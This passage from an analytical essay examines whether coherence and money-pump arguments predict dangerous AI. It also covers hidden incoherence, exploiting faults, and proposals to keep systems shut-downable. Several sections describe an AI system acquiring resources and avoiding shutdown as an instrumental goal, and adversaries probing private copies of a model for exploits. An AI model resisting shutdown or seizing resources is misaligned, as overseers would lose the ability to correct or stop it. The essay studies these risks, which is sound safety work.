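Hidden incoherence is compatible with this prediction. Suppose an advanced system is confident of thousands of interlocking claims that resemble the random parity equations. Human testers who check every pair and triple will find nothing wrong, even if the whole collection allows a very profitable Dutch book. A fully coherent system would give them the same answers, so passing their tests is no evidence about the larger sets of claims they couldn't check.

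Whether a system appears coherent also depends on the observer. A tester with a better solver might find a Dutch book that the human testers missed, and the same system would then appear incoherent to that tester.

An agent also can't always remove a fault that people can predict. The exploiter in the factoring bet can predict that a much more capable system will misprice the digits, and a dishonest trainer can predict the effect of a planted backdoor, but the system can't correct either fault.

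Yudkowsky could answer that the factoring example shows only ignorance. The article suggests that advanced agents might meet a standard of rationality for agents with limited computation, which wouldn't count such cases as faults, but it says nobody knows what this standard would be. In the article's own example, an agent assigns a theorem a probability of 0.4, then assigns 0.6 to the theorem and a lemma together, because thinking about the lemma suggests a proof. The second probability should be no higher than the first, but the agent never held both at the same time.

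The article lists other exceptions. An agent may keep a predictable fault if it does no damage. The process that produces the agent might systematically overlook one kind of incoherence. Or developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power and prevent it from changing itself.

The prediction concerns systems far more optimized than current language models, so these models do not test it. Most of them show incoherence when asked a few related questions. The ring attack on the Go engine KataGo is a closer test, although it exploited a mistaken evaluation rather than an incoherence. It suggests that, with enough computation, people may be able to find a fault they could not have predicted by thinking about the system.

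So it is reasonable to infer that an agent will appear coherent where faults would be damaging, common and easy to predict. This conclusion is about what observers can find, and it doesn't extend to an adversary who searches harder than they do or writes the questions.

### What the conclusion about danger needs

We can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. Bales illustrates this with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. Any behaviour maximizes expected utility given suitable utilities, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had also argued.

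Grace replies that a system's actual preferences matter, not only whether an outsider could invent preferences that fit its behaviour. If the agent swapping fruit really cares about fruit and money, it is wasting pennies and has a reason to stop. She expects systems reformed in this way to keep roughly their original goals and pursue them with less waste. This makes some kinds of behaviour more likely, though it rules none out.

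Coherence does not determine which goals a system has. A program whose only goal is to finish today's crossword can be perfectly coherent. Bales suggests that the danger comes from goals without limits of time, place or amount, such as winning as many chess games as possible. Having more resources and running for longer would help a system achieve almost any such goal. The exploitability argument gives no reason to expect these goals, so anyone who predicts danger has to argue separately that systems will have them.

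The danger also doesn't require coherence everywhere. Suppose an AI system has three possible projects and prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each project needs computers, money and time. The circular preferences make the system's final choice unpredictable, but whichever project it is working on, it has a reason to acquire more of these resources and to avoid being shut down.

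*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes the same point about institutions. It responds to Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher who argued in 2023 that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, where coherence broadly means pursuing a single consistent goal. Respondents to his survey rated the US Congress among the least coherent organizations. The reply argues that Congress would still effectively pursue intermediate goals if it had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted.

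A commenter on Thornley's post proposes asking which AI systems will succeed in the world and whether those systems will tend to seek resources and survival. If they do, it matters little whether they satisfy every axiom. These questions are better for predicting danger because we can answer them with evidence about how systems behave in the situations they actually face.

Some arguments about AI risk do depend on the assumption that AI systems will maximize expected utility. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* objects that many accounts of AI risk assume this, even though no human or animal maximizes expected utility and deep learning seems unlikely to produce a system that does. If this is right, proofs about ideal maximizers and much of the safety research on them may have little bearing on real systems. That would be a serious problem for those accounts, but systems that don't maximize expected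 utility could still be dangerous.

Incoherence makes a system less dangerous when it disrupts the system's plans. Grace compares such a system to two people who want to drive to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel, so they don't get far in either direction. A language model that gives unrelated answers in separate conversations may have similar trouble with long plans, unless it keeps notes. But incoherence this disruptive is easy to notice, and developers who want capable systems have good reason to remove it. The faults most likely to survive are those that seldom affect what the system does, so they do the least to reduce the danger.

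Hidden incoherence is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, just as capability is weak evidence that it is fully coherent. A system could be incoherent about thousands of obscure claims and still pursue a harmful goal steadily for years.

### Rare faults in important decisions

Hidden incoherence could also be dangerous in itself. Developers train and test AI systems mostly on common situations, so faults are most likely to remain in unusual ones. Some of these, such as a war or a failing power grid, are also where a bad decision does the most damage.

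Suppose a fault affects one decision in 10 million. A test of a million decisions has about a 90% chance of missing it. If 1,000 copies of the system then make 10,000 decisions a day each, the fault will appear about once a day. If each occurrence costs a billion dollars, the average loss is 100 dollars per decision. The developer has an enormous incentive to remove the fault, but may not learn of it before the first loss.

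A preference cycle can do harm in a single decision, without any repeated trades. Imagine a system that controls a power line during a storm. It prefers waiting for an operator to cutting power to a district, because a mistaken cut could hurt people. It prefers cutting power to overloading the line, which is safer for the equipment. And it prefers overloading the line to waiting, because that keeps the power on. If the system compares two options and then compares the winner with the remaining one, its decision depends on the order:

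| First comparison | Winner | Compared with | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait or cut power | Wait | Overload | Overload the line |
| Cut power or overload | Cut power | Wait | Wait for an operator |
| Overload or wait | Overload | Cut power | Cut power |

Anyone who controls the order of the comparisons can choose the outcome. They collect no fee, so a system that only monitored for lost money wouldn't detect this. A policy of never choosing something worse than a rejected option doesn't settle the decision either, because each of the three options is worse than one of the others. Under the break-even condition for exploiters, one decision this important can justify a search for incoherence that thousands of small trades would not.

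A stronger AI system would be a dangerous opponent because it could have enough computing power to find faults that the weaker system and its developers missed. Bales notes that an adversary with access to an AI system's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier. With its own copy of the system, the adversary could search for exploits in private and approach the real system only once it had one that worked.

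People might hope to use hidden faults in the same way, to control an AI system that had become dangerous. According to a commenter on Thornley's post, the usual prediction is only that AI systems will be coherent enough that "we can't rely on incoherence in order to shut them down". The difficulty of finding faults supports this caution, because the people in charge would have to find a suitable fault in a system more capable than themselves, and keep the system from finding and removing it before they needed it.

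Deliberate design may be more promising than searching for accidental faults. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. If money pumps forced every capable agent to complete its preferences, such a system would be under pressure to lose this feature. The policy that protects Frank suggests that the system could keep its incomplete preferences without being exploited, but it doesn't show whether training can reliably produce such a system.
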